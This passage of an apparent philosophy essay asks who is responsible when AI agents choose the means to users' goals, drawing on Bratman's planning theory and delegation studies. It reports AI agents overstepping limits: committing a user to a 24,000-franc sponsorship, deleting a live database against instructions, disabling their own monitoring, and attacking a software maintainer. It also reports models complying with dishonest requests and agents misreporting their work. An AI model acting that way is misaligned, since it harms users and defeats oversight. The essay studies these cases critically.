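The abstract probably goes too far. The experiments show that people take later options into account, but they don't show that people never settle on an end first. The woman who has decided to visit her brother in Lisbon doesn't recalculate the value of the trip every time she looks at a timetable. Bratman's theory also lets her reconsider for a good reason, such as a price she can't afford. So on either theory, an agent that finds that a means has a serious drawback should be open to reconsidering the end.

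The formula may also stop being true because future systems might revise their ends as well as their plans, as humans and other animals do. Chai and Railton point out that the idea of agency doesn't require an agent's ends to come from outside.

### Agency without a mind

The philosopher Luciano Floridi agrees that AI systems act, but denies that they have minds. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) applies this view to ChatGPT and other generative models. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, he thinks AI solves problems and has serious consequences without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. In his view, this breaks with our long-held assumption that acting intelligently requires being intelligent.

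This builds on criteria that Floridi proposed with Jeff Sanders in 2004. As Fourie explains them, the criteria are that an agent and its environment can act on each other, that the agent can change its state without a direct prompt from outside, and that it can change the rules by which it does so. Heyneman's agent easily meets the first criterion. It meets the second modestly, since the loop kept it working between replies. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because the model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, although it can write itself new instructions.

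Floridi's position is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent was the author. If authorship requires practical reasoning, and the agent does no genuine reasoning, then the agent bought the sponsorship but nobody decided to buy it. Ward and colleagues would say that the agent bought it with an intention, meaning that its choice depends in a certain way on what the choice would bring about. Floridi evidently thinks an intention requires more than that.

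Two papers criticize his position. *Transforming Agency* warns of the dangers of thinking of AI as agency without intelligence. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* doubts that language models lack intelligence, but also questions whether they are agents, and proposes reserving the word "agent" for things that something can be "up to". The sponsorship plainly wasn't up to Heyneman at three in the morning. Whether it was up to the agent depends on whether being able to do one thing or another is enough, or the agent also has to understand what it is doing.

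The weaker requirement seems sufficient for locating the choice. To explain why Heyneman got a sponsorship rather than a few refusals, we have to look at how the agent compared its options. We can call the agent the author of the choice in this limited sense without assuming that it understood what a franc was.

### What people still answer for

Even if the agent made the decision itself, that doesn't excuse Heyneman, any more than a guard dog's choice excuses an owner who left the gate open. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson complains that ordinary users now give control of their passwords and credit cards to systems that nobody has validated.

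In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) asks whether humans are always responsible for what AI systems do. He tentatively suggests that AI systems, like companies, might themselves be responsible agents under certain conditions. If an AI system ever met those conditions, it could bear some of the blame. Until then, the fact that a system chose a subgoal itself changes what the people around it are responsible for, but they are still the only ones who can be held responsible.

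People also influence decisions they don't make. In the numerical example, the agent counted Heyneman's debt as a cost of 3. If it had counted the debt as 9, the sponsorship would have been worth only 1, and the agent would have sent more emails. Tasklet and the company that trained the model had considerable influence over how heavily the agent weighed debt, and Heyneman could have raised the cost by mentioning his budget. They can be held responsible for this influence even though none of them chose the sponsorship.

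Responsibility also depends on whether the harm was a means or a side effect. If an agent causes debt as a side effect, its developers may be able to fix the problem by penalizing debt more heavily, since the agent has no reason to seek it. A coffee robot has a reason to resist being switched off, so if its developers block one way of resisting, it may look for another. Developers who know that a harmful step helps their system reach its goal therefore have to take more care than those who know only that the step sometimes happens.

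Finally, Heyneman can't give the organisers a full explanation. He can tell them why he wanted a place and why he left the agent running, but he can't say why it chose a sponsorship, because those reasons weren't his. Finding out requires keeping the log and being able to rerun the agent from it, and Tasklet is much better placed to do that than he is.

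## Whether intending a goal includes intending means chosen by another

Even if the agent chose the sponsorship, Heyneman may have intended it too. People often reason that anyone who intends an end also intends the means to it. If that holds for delegated work, a user intends every subgoal her agent chooses to reach her goal, and it hardly matters who chose them.

The woman who has decided to visit her brother in Lisbon makes a simpler case than Heyneman. Suppose she tells an AI agent to book her a cheap flight for the first week of June, and it books one with a nine-hour layover in Frankfurt. The reasoning would go like this:

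1. She intends to get to Lisbon.
2. The agent selected the Frankfurt flight as the means of getting there.
3. So she intends to take the Frankfurt flight.

### Some way to Lisbon

Bratman uses the term "means-end coherence" for the demand to fill in a partial plan in good time. It requires the woman to settle on some adequate way of getting to Lisbon, such as a direct flight, a train or a lift from a friend. Since nothing requires her to take the Frankfurt flight, she can rationally intend to reach Lisbon without intending to go through Frankfurt.

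Bratman, Israel and Pollack give an example in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that supports the view that intending a goal need not include intending the means used to reach it. Someone plans to spend all her cash at lunch and also plans to buy a book. The two plans are consistent, because she can pay for the book by card. If she also planned to pay for the book in cash, her plans would conflict. So the plan to buy a book can't already contain a plan to pay cash, even if she changes her mind about lunch and ends up paying cash.

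The inference does work when there is only one means and the person knows it. Someone who knows that the ferry is the only way to an island can't coherently intend to go there while refusing to take the ferry. But the agent's choice of the Frankfurt flight doesn't make it the only flight. The woman may come to intend the layover later, once she has read the confirmation and decided to go along with it. She might then pack a long novel and tell her brother that she will land late. But she did not have that intention when the agent made the booking.

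She may well have intended all along to take whatever flight the agent booked, but it doesn't follow that she intended to take the particular flight it chose. If you tell a waiter to bring you whatever is good tonight, you intend to eat what he brings, but you don't yet intend to eat octopus. Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, describes someone who intends to be at a party and doesn't care how he gets there, even if somebody takes him while he is asleep. He has committed himself to working towards being at the party, whatever that turns out to involve, but not to any particular way of doing it.

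We can also tell what people intend by what they go on to do. Someone who intends to spend nine hours in Frankfurt will think about how to spend them, and won't arrange to be somewhere else at the time. Before the woman reads the confirmation, she might agree to meet her brother for lunch at an hour when she will still be in Germany. That would be irrational if she intended the layover, but it is reasonable if she doesn't know about it. Similarly, a man who intended to buy a sponsorship would have needed a plan for finding 24,000 francs, and Heyneman went to bed without one.

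Sometimes a particular means is part of the goal. Ferrero imagines that the party guest wants to arrive in his new car to impress people, and otherwise doesn't care about being there. A taxi would then get him to the party without giving him what he wanted. Similarly, if Heyneman had wanted the organisers to invite him for his ideas, a paid place wouldn't have given him what he wanted. But he had asked for a speaking slot or at least some meetings, so being invited for his ideas doesn't seem to have been part of his goal.

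### Two games and one hit

Even if Heyneman did not intend the sponsorship, he may still have to answer for it, because people may be answerable for more than what they intend. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) gives us a reason to think so by separating what people intend from what they do intentionally.

Bratman attacks what he calls the Simple View, which holds that you must intend to do something in order to do it intentionally. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, guiding a missile towards a target in each. Both games are hard, and he doubts he will hit either target. He also knows he can't hit both, because the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Hitting either one earns a reward, so he tries for each to improve his chances. He hits target 1 through skill, in the way he was trying to.

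The player seems to have hit target 1 intentionally. On the Simple View, he must then have intended to hit it. But he was trying equally hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended that as well. He would then have two intentions that he knew he couldn't carry out together, which is irrational. Yet his strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that the player hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit either target, and that the Simple View is therefore false.

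A defender of the Simple View might say that the player intended to hit *one of the two targets*, and that this is all he did intentionally. Bratman accepts this description for someone who fires a single gun at two targets that are close together, hoping to hit one or the other. But the player steers each missile by watching its target, and he stops trying for target 1 when he sees that he has hit it. It would be odd to say that he didn't hit that target intentionally.

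Something must still connect the player's hit to his intentions, and Bratman introduces the notion of motivational potential to do this. An action is in the motivational potential of an intention if, given what the person wants and believes, he could do it intentionally while carrying out that intention. The player may intend only to *try* for each target, but hitting target 1 is within the motivational potential of that intention. Bratman acknowledges that he has named the connection without explaining it, and he leaves it to a fuller theory of action to specify which actions qualify.

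Bratman does sketch some of the conditions, including one for side effects. Suppose a marathon runner knows that the race will wear down his sneakers, which are a family heirloom, and he thinks about this as he runs. He doesn't intend to wear them down, since he isn't looking for ways to do it and doesn't adjust his running to the state of the soles. Still, Bratman thinks the runner wears them down intentionally.

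We use the word "intentionally" partly to pick out what people are responsible for. As the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick noted, we can't escape responsibility for bad consequences we foresaw by pleading that we didn't want them. But when we say what someone intends, we are trying to explain how he thinks and what he will do next. If we let our wish to hold him responsible decide what he intended, we will credit him with intentions that explain nothing he does.

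People make this mistake when they say that Heyneman "must have intended" the sponsorship because he shouldn't get away with it. They can hold him responsible for it even if he didn't intend it.

### When someone else picks the target

The video-game argument shows that responsibility doesn't require an intention, but it gives us no reason to think Heyneman bought the sponsorship intentionally. The player's hit counts as intentional because he was trying to hit that target and succeeded through his own skill. Heyneman wasn't trying to buy a sponsorship, and the purchase was made through the agent's skill rather than his.

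The argument carries over better when the goal-setter has picked the options herself. Suppose a tenant likes two flats and has a separate AI agent apply for each. She knows that the letting office cancels both applications if both are about to succeed, but decides two attempts are worth the risk. One agent gets her the flat on Mill Street. She can't have rationally intended to rent each flat, for the same reason as the player, but we would naturally say that she rented this one intentionally. The agents did the work, but she had chosen which flat each one tried to get.

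The sneakers case depends on foresight rather than skill, so it applies more easily to what another agent does. If Heyneman had gone to bed expecting his agent to run up a large bill, he would be much like the runner. He could hardly say that the bill had nothing to do with him because he only wanted a speaking slot. But the runner knows exactly what will happen to his sneakers, while someone who is vaguely aware that AI agents sometimes do strange things has not foreseen a sponsorship.

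It also doesn't rule out intending that someone else act. Bratman allows that a person who controls how someone else acts can intend that the other person act that way. Ferrero also thinks you can intend what someone else does, but he holds that the other person's action is then a separate undertaking. If you decide to go to a party and later drive there, your driving continues what you began by deciding. But if you get your brother to bring the drinks, you are relying on him to begin and complete an undertaking of his own.

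Ferrero adds that a person can achieve something just by watching events go his way, as long as he is ready to step in. This makes supervision important. Heyneman could not guide the negotiation while he was asleep, but he would have been guiding it, without typing a word, if he had sat at his desk, read the agent's draft acceptance and let it go out.

Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, sees less of a gap between one person's intentions and another's. He argues that when people act together, they must be able to act directly on each other's intentions, much as they act on their own. If your friend has decided that the two of you will leave at noon, you might start packing without deciding the matter again. A user could treat her agent's booking in the same way and set off for the airport. But even if Roth is right and people can act together with AI agents in the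 required sense, his argument concerns what she does once she knows about the booking, so it doesn't cover Heyneman, who couldn't act on a decision he hadn't heard about.

### The filter that stays behind

In 1988, Bratman and colleagues turned the planning theory into a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think. It has four main parts:

- A **means-end reasoner** takes an unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it.
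- A **compatibility filter** throws out proposals that conflict with the agent's existing plans.
- A **filter override** looks for proposals that deserve a hearing even though they conflict with those plans.
- A **deliberation process** weighs whatever is left and adds the winner to the plan.

Another component proposes options when the agent's surroundings change. The filter has to be quick because it exists to save the agent from weighing every option, and Bratman and colleagues accept that it may sometimes let through a bad option or block a good one. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the override must also take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time.

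An imaginary robot called Rosie, which repairs computer equipment, illustrates how the parts work together. Rosie plans to fix a blank screen by replacing the display tube, but on arrival it finds that the contrast is off. Turning up the contrast conflicts with the plan to replace the tube, so the filter would normally discard that option. But the option is so much cheaper than a new tube that it triggers the override, and after deliberating Rosie turns up the contrast.

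When a person delegates a task, these jobs no longer all belong to the same agent. The woman's plan to visit Lisbon gives the AI agent a problem for its means-end reasoning. But she would filter the solutions using what she knows about the rest of her life, including the 300 euros she can spend and the dinner she has promised to cook on the night she arrives. The AI agent doesn't know these things unless someone tells it or it can find out. It can therefore solve the problem competently and still propose a plan she would have rejected at once.

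Present-day agents don't usually contain four separate modules like Rosie's, but there is good evidence that they can do the means-end reasoning without the filter. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave agents 48 tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory, and left out different parts of the instructions. They tested five models in four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs. The results for complete instructions and for instructions with one part missing were as follows:

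| What the instructions left out | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent usually failed to finish if it didn't know the goal, but if it didn't know the constraints, it worked as well as before and broke them.

We shouldn't expect agents to fail as often in ordinary use as the 4.7% figure suggests, because the researchers scored them on rules that nobody had told them and supplied tools that would break those rules. The result shows that an agent can be good at a task without sharing the goal-setter's other commitments, but it doesn't show that the agents were careless. The agents also rarely asked questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if someone had answered every question the agents asked, they would have kept to the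 unstated rules in only 9.4% of runs.

An agent can sometimes work out a constraint that nobody has stated. A user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't want to lose work that has no backup, and an agent can check for backups first. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 simulated scenarios in which an agent could discover such unstated requirements by exploring its environment. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. However, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, which lowers the scores, and developers have since released much stronger models.

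Whether an agent asks its user for clarification depends partly on the scaffold, the software around the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that one model asked in 31.8% of runs in its own company's scaffold but in only 10.5% in another, where it tended to stop at a silent dry run instead. So the people who build scaffolds have some control over whether the goal-setter gets to apply her filter.

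Stating a constraint doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a firm's live database, although the firm's founder had repeatedly told it not to make changes. Agents can also read too much into what people say. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had taken routine instructions as permission for acts nobody had requested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

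The 1988 design also suggests when an agent should check with its user. Cariani stresses that an override only reopens deliberation and doesn't adopt the new option. The sponsorship was a good candidate for an override because it came with the place Heyneman wanted but cost far more than he could pay. Since it was his money, he should have been the one to decide whether the place was worth it. Even an agent that knew nothing about his finances could have recognised that 24,000 francs was a lot to promise on someone else's behalf.

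Asking also has drawbacks. In another scenario, Rosie works out that repairing the old tube would be slightly better than replacing it, but it has spent so long on the comparison that it would have done better to fit the new tube and move on to the next job. It would likewise be silly for an agent to wake Heyneman to choose between two similar hotels at the same price, though it would have been well worth waking him about the sponsorship.

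### A three-part test

We still need a way to tell which of an agent's subgoals fall within the plan that a person handed over. The following test is a reconstruction from the planning theory, not something that Bratman proposes. It asks three questions:

1. Does the subgoal serve the goal?
2. Does it fit the goal-setter's other commitments, as far as the system could have known them?
3. Would the goal-setter accept it on learning of it?

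These questions roughly correspond to means-end reasoning, the filter and deliberation. A subgoal that passes all three is the kind of step the goal-setter left room for. Although the agent chose it and she didn't intend it before she knew about it, she can't fairly disown it. For the third question, we have to imagine that she learns of the subgoal before she knows how it turns out. If a strike grounds the Frankfurt flight, she will wish the agent had booked another one, but that doesn't show she would have refused the Frankfurt booking beforehand.

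The Frankfurt flight has a long layover, but it gets the woman to Lisbon. She asked for something cheap, and cheap flights often involve long waits, so she would probably accept it reluctantly. The flight therefore passes. If the agent could see in her calendar that she was cooking dinner on the night she arrived, and the flight landed at eleven, the flight fails the second question and the agent made a mistake. If she can't stand Frankfurt airport but never said so, only the answer to the third question changes. She may then want a different flight, but she has little reason to complain about the agent.

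The Davos sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, but it was not part of the plan he handed over. If the agent went against his original instructions, as the *New York Times* reported, the sponsorship clearly fails the second question. If he never mentioned money, the answer depends on what the agent could have found out about his finances. Either way, the sponsorship fails the third question, because he said that he couldn't pay. He did eventually pay to attend, but under a different and much cheaper arrangement.

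**Theft for an innocent goal.** Suppose a household robot whose job is to keep the kitchen stocked takes a box of eggs from the neighbour's doorstep. This serves the goal, but nobody should have to tell the robot not to steal for its owner. The theft fails the second question, and with most owners it will also fail the third.

But suppose the owner laughs and makes an omelette. She has accepted the theft, although the robot had no reason to expect that she would. She is now responsible for eating the neighbour's eggs and ought to replace them, but the plan she gave the robot didn't allow for stealing. If she had been feeding her family on stolen food for years and the robot knew it, the theft could pass all three questions. That result is right, because the test is about what belongs to a person's plan, and a dishonest plan can include dishonest steps. If the theft passes the test, the owner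 is more responsible for it.

**A substituted goal.** The coding agent that attacked a software maintainer was assigned to fix bugs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that after he rejected its code because an AI wrote it, the agent published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. If the agent was trying to get the code accepted, the post arguably served the operator's goal, but it fails on the other two questions. If the log instead shows that the agent had given up on the code and was working only to discredit him, the post fails on the first question, because it no longer served any goal the operator had set.

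The operator's later approval couldn't change this. If he read the post, enjoyed it and shared it with his friends, he would then have his own goal of embarrassing the maintainer, and he would be responsible for pursuing it. But he still wouldn't have set that goal when he told the agent to fix bugs.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

The first answer depends on how we describe Heyneman's goal. A sponsorship he can't afford serves the goal of getting into Davos, but not the goal of promoting his startup without bankrupting it. He could sincerely have given either description, and he probably never chose between them.

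It is also hard to say what a system could have known. An agent with access to Heyneman's email might have found his bank statements, but he might not have wanted it to read them. It could also have asked him, but if we count everything an agent could learn by asking, it could have known about almost any commitment he had, and the second question would be far too strict. A better standard is what the agent could have learned by checking as much as the stakes justified. That includes asking him before making a 24,000-franc agreement, but may only include looking at the budget before choosing a hotel. People will disagree about the cases in between.

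The goal-setter may also have no settled view. Suppose the agent had found Heyneman a free place on a panel on a subject he knew little about. He might have accepted if he was feeling bold and refused the next morning. His answer might also depend on whether the agent asked him first or told him it had already agreed, because people often put up with things they would have refused in advance. If there is no fact about what he would have said, we can't use the test to decide whether the panel belonged to his plan. The agent should have asked, since only Heyneman could settle the question.

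### Carelessness about means

A goal-setter can be responsible for a subgoal that fails the test. If you put a pan of oil on the stove to make chips and go to chat with a neighbour, you don't intend to burn down the kitchen, and you may not even think of the risk. We would still blame you, because you should have thought of it. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. It requires neither intending the harm nor foreseeing it, so it covers more than cases like that of the runner, who knew what would happen to his sneakers.

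We can hold users responsible without inferring that they intended the means because they intended the goal. If Heyneman was careless about the limits he set before going to bed, the sponsorship can be partly the result of his carelessness even if it was not part of his plan.

When users have to take care is also changing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that users have fewer chances to correct more autonomous agents along the way, so they tend to rely more on setting constraints beforehand or stopping the agent after something has gone wrong. Huang and colleagues recommend that users begin by stating which operations and data the agent may use, because agents seldom ask about constraints. A user who knows this and still leaves out an obvious limit is more careless than one who has never used an agent and assumes it will check with her, as a person would.

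Some limits are so basic that a user can't be blamed for leaving them out. The owner of the kitchen robot had no reason to tell it not to steal unless she had some warning that it might. If anyone was negligent about the eggs, it was the people who sold her a robot that would steal unless told not to.

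## How people behave and feel when they leave the means to a system

A user who forgets to set a spending limit is careless at worst, but people can also leave the means open because the quickest way to their goal is one they would be ashamed to ask for. A restaurant owner might tell an agent to get her online rating above 4.5 by Christmas, suspect that it will post fake reviews, and deliberately not ask whether it will. Experiments suggest that many people give in to this kind of temptation, though how many do depends a great deal on how they give their instructions.

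### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine can do the cheating for them. In the main task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, so honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting a six every time earned 60 cents.

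In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had to let a simple program do the reporting, and differed in how they told it what to do.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
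| A program trained on examples | Picked an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The program with the dial started from the true rolls and changed numbers at random until the total matched the setting, so a participant could collect up to 25 extra cents without saying that a 1 should become a 6.

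The researchers then repeated the experiment with 801 people, but let those offered a program report the rolls themselves instead. About half of them delegated, and the delegators were about as honest as their counterparts in the first experiment. The vaguer interfaces didn't attract more delegators, although Köbis and colleagues had expected them to. The dial affected what delegators asked for but not how many people delegated.

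Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it without thinking would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% figure. But people don't seem to have set it at random. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half cheated as much as they could, at least about twice what chance would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead of counting cheats. Still, someone who moved the dial one notch from accuracy may have been trying to compromise more than to lie.

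### Why the dial might tempt people

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to cheat because they don't like to see themselves as dishonest or to have others see them that way. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" makes the dishonesty hard to ignore, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets people have the money without spelling out the lie. In the institute's summary, Köbis says that people are more willing to behave unethically through machines when "they don't have to say it outright".

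The results fit this explanation, but the experiments didn't directly measure how much cheating bothered people. The researchers asked participants afterwards about feelings such as guilt, and the answers showed no clear pattern. The explanation also suggests that people who wrote explicit rules should have been about as honest as people who reported the rolls themselves, because they had to state outright any intention to cheat. But honesty fell from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps writing a dishonest rule once is easier than entering a false number ten times, or perhaps cheating is easier when a program carries out the rule.

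Participants may also have taken the dial as permission. If researchers build a machine with a setting marked "maximize profit", a participant could reasonably suppose that they don't much mind if people use it. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" made little difference, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the researchers were still offering the setting. Outside the laboratory, a company that sells pricing software with an "aggressive" mode could similarly give its customers a reason to think that whatever the mode does is acceptable.

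### Asking in words

People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and when participants did so, the sharp fall in honesty did not appear. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people report die rolls themselves and write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is close to the figure for explicit rules and far below the roughly 85% for the dial.

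This is a little surprising, because people can be as vague as they like in ordinary language. A participant could have just written "do as well as you can for me". Perhaps people who have to compose a request notice what they are asking for, or perhaps the participants were vaguer than they admitted. When other people read the instructions without knowing who they were for, they judged that about 40% requested cheating. Most of the difference came from requests for partial cheating, where it is hardest to tell a hint from an innocent remark.

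Participants also did not request more cheating from machines than from humans in the die-roll task. In a second task, they earned money and then had to declare it for a tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of that income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a real but small difference.

The agents differed much more. In the die-roll task, human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests, even though they could earn a bonus by complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 behaved broadly like GPT-4. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents would comply. The dial results are less likely to be out of date, because they concern what people chose and the programs involved were not language models.

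A human assistant can refuse a shady request or ask the boss whether she means it. If AI agents do neither, people who hint at cheating will get it more often, even if they hint no more than before. People can also get a dishonest result by choosing a dishonest agent. In another experiment, participants saw past reports of die rolls before picking a human or machine agent. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

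### Hoping not to be asked

A participant who set the dial to maximum profit intended some false reports, even if she left it to the program to decide which rolls to change. The program could only report die rolls, so it could earn extra money only by reporting them falsely, and the researchers had explained how it worked. She might say that she only chose a goal and the machine chose the means, but that gives her much less of an excuse than she may feel it does.

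The restaurant owner's case is harder because there are honest ways to improve a rating. Her agent could reply to complaints, find out which dishes people dislike, or invite regular customers to write reviews. She would be happy if this worked, so she doesn't intend the fake reviews. But she expects them and is willing to let them happen. She is like Bratman's marathon runner, who knows he is wearing out his heirloom sneakers. Unlike him, she has also worded her request so that nobody can say she asked for the fake reviews. That makes her more blameworthy than someone who hadn't thought about them.

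We could tell the two apart by having the agent ask, "May I write some of the reviews myself?" An owner who hadn't thought about it would be glad the agent asked and would probably say no. An owner who had been vague on purpose would wish it hadn't asked, because now she has to refuse or explicitly approve the fraud.

This is a problem for the idea that a subgoal belongs to someone's plan only if she would accept it on learning of it. The second owner might well refuse if asked outright. Yet she wants the fake reviews to remain possible, so it would be odd if her refusal showed that they were not part of what she had in mind. The reviews fall outside her plan if she would refuse because she thinks they are wrong or too risky, but within it if she only minds being on record.

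People cheated less when they had to spell out what they wanted as rules than when they set a dial, which suggests that questions like this would prevent some cheating. But nobody in these experiments had to answer a question from an agent, and some people might approve a proposal they would never have made themselves.

Vague goals have led to harm outside the laboratory too. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-hailing algorithm that encouraged drivers to move elsewhere to create a shortage and push up fares, and a writing tool that turned customers' vague guidance into specific but false reviews. The institute's summary says that systems like the pricing algorithms were probably never told to cheat and were just following loosely defined profit goals. These cases show that a vague goal can lead a system to use means nobody specified. Showing that anyone kept a goal vague for that reason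 would take further evidence about what the people involved expected and whether they avoided finding out more.

### Agency laundering

When someone complains about the fake reviews, the owner may say that the software handles all that. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, have a name for this kind of evasion. They say that a person launders her agency when:

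1. she is morally responsible for some area of activity;
2. she makes sure that a process, a person or some other entity plays a causal part in it;
3. she suggests, openly or not, that this entity has morally important qualities, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. this hides how much she herself contributed to what happened;
5. as a result, she fails to give an adequate account of it.

Rubel and colleagues' main example involves no technology. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but she doesn't want to face its angry teachers. So she hands the decision to a committee of people who she knows want to abolish it too. When the teachers protest, she tells them it was the committee's decision. Rubel and colleagues think this wrongs the teachers even if the subject should have been abolished, because they can no longer ask her for her real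 reasons.

Suppose the chair has the same opinion and can predict the same result, but appoints a committee because she believes departments should govern themselves democratically. She isn't laundering anything. She owes her colleagues an explanation of why she set up the committee, and she can give an honest one. So delegating a decision whose outcome you can predict isn't wrong in itself.

By these conditions, the restaurant owner launders her agency if she presents the agent as an ordinary marketing service and lets people think she had no idea what it might do. If she admits she suspected it and chose not to ask, she is still to blame for the reviews, but she isn't hiding her part in them. Heyneman doesn't seem to have laundered his agency, since he set an agent to work and told a newspaper what happened.

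People can also launder their agency without having planned anything. In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica found that it could buy Facebook advertisements aimed at users in an antisemitic category, which Facebook's algorithms had generated from what people wrote in their profiles. The system also suggested more categories to enlarge the audience. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that the company had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues don't doubt this, but they say it doesn't explain why Facebook let the algorithms run with so little supervision. It is less clear that Facebook hid its own part, as the fourth condition requires, since everyone knew the algorithms were Facebook's and the company promised to fix the problem.

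Facebook's case also shows how laundering can overlap with negligence. Rubel and colleagues think the company's responsibility depended on what it could reasonably have known, not just on what it did know, and that it can launder only as much responsibility as it had. Saying "nobody could have predicted this" can itself be a way of laundering. If a toy company sells a robot without checking whether it might knock over a toddler, then blames the unpredictability of machine learning, it is using the idea of a responsibility gap to avoid a question it could answer.

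A user can avoid all this by giving her own reasons. Rubel and colleagues discuss a Wisconsin case in which a judge sentenced Eric Loomis after consulting software that predicts reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed the use of such predictions only if other, independent factors supported the sentence, so the judge could not justify it just by pointing to the software. Someone who uses an AI agent can likewise say why she gave it its goal, what she expected it to do and which limits she set.

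### Errors and overstepped authority

Most people who use AI agents aren't trying to get away with anything, and many are uneasy about letting a system choose the means. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants did the die-roll or tax task themselves and also delegated it. Afterward, 74% said they would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

The 20 computer science students in *Assistant or Actor?* used OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files and send messages, for five everyday jobs: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two busy days and checking an assignment before submission. After each job, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10, and the wish to be asked was highest, at 4.65.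 The assignment check, which the study had classed as a higher-stakes job, scored 3.80 for trust and 2.40 for asking first. But in that job the agent only had to say which file was ready, and the student could check the file before doing anything with it.

The researchers call unease about unauthorised actions "delegation regret". All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as a risk in the email task. One thought it might be risky to ask the agent to send the message without checking it first, but said the agent had done a good job with the information.

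The agent may not have exceeded its authority, though, since the task was to draft *and send* an email. One student admitted having told the agent to send it, but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail" to stop it from doing so before someone had reviewed the text. This makes sense if we think of the request as a partial plan. The student had decided to email the professor, but wanted to read the draft before deciding whether to send it.

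The study also doesn't fully separate overstepping from poor work. The students rated the email's success at 3.70, while the other four results scored at least 4.30. After each task, the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky, which invites people to mention worries they might not have raised otherwise. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without being asked to and without telling them. This is better evidence about overstepping, because the schedule was useful and the file did no harm.

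*Babysitting AI Agents* covers far more cases, though in less depth. Its researchers collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a job, and it identified 6,623 of them in 4,367 posts. The complaints fell into seven groups:

| Complaint | Share |
|---|---|
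| Wasting time or money, or stopping too early | 29.0% |
| Departing from instructions or from a plan | 26.8% |
| Misreporting what the agent did or found | 17.3% |
| Misjudging the limits of its authority | 15.7% |
| Flattery, overconfidence and similar social faults | 6.8% |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% |
| Passing a check while missing its point | 1.9% |

On these figures, overstepped authority is a fairly common complaint but not the main one. The group includes agents that did work outside the task (7.5% of all complaints), agents that did something consequential without asking (4.2%), and agents that asked too often (only 1.2%). We can't use these figures to decide whether users mind errors more than overstepping, because the researchers deliberately left out the plainest errors, those in which an agent wasn't capable of the job. They also warn that Reddit posts show what kinds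 of failure occur, but not how often.

They then asked 73 experienced users to rate the seriousness of these failures from descriptions. Getting around security controls scored highest, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing private information, at 4.14. Asking for unnecessary permission scored only 1.93. So these users would much rather put up with needless questions than have an agent get around security controls.

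Users also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 types of failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and many were imagining a failure they had never met, so the ratings are better evidence of what users fear than of what they fail to notice. They still give us a reason not to treat silence as consent, because someone who never objects to her agent's methods may not know what they are.

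In a larger survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) showed 289 American adults nine tasks each from a set of 45. For each task, they asked how much of it people would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole thing. People chose the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication tasks, and least willing to hand over those involving mental health and emotional support.

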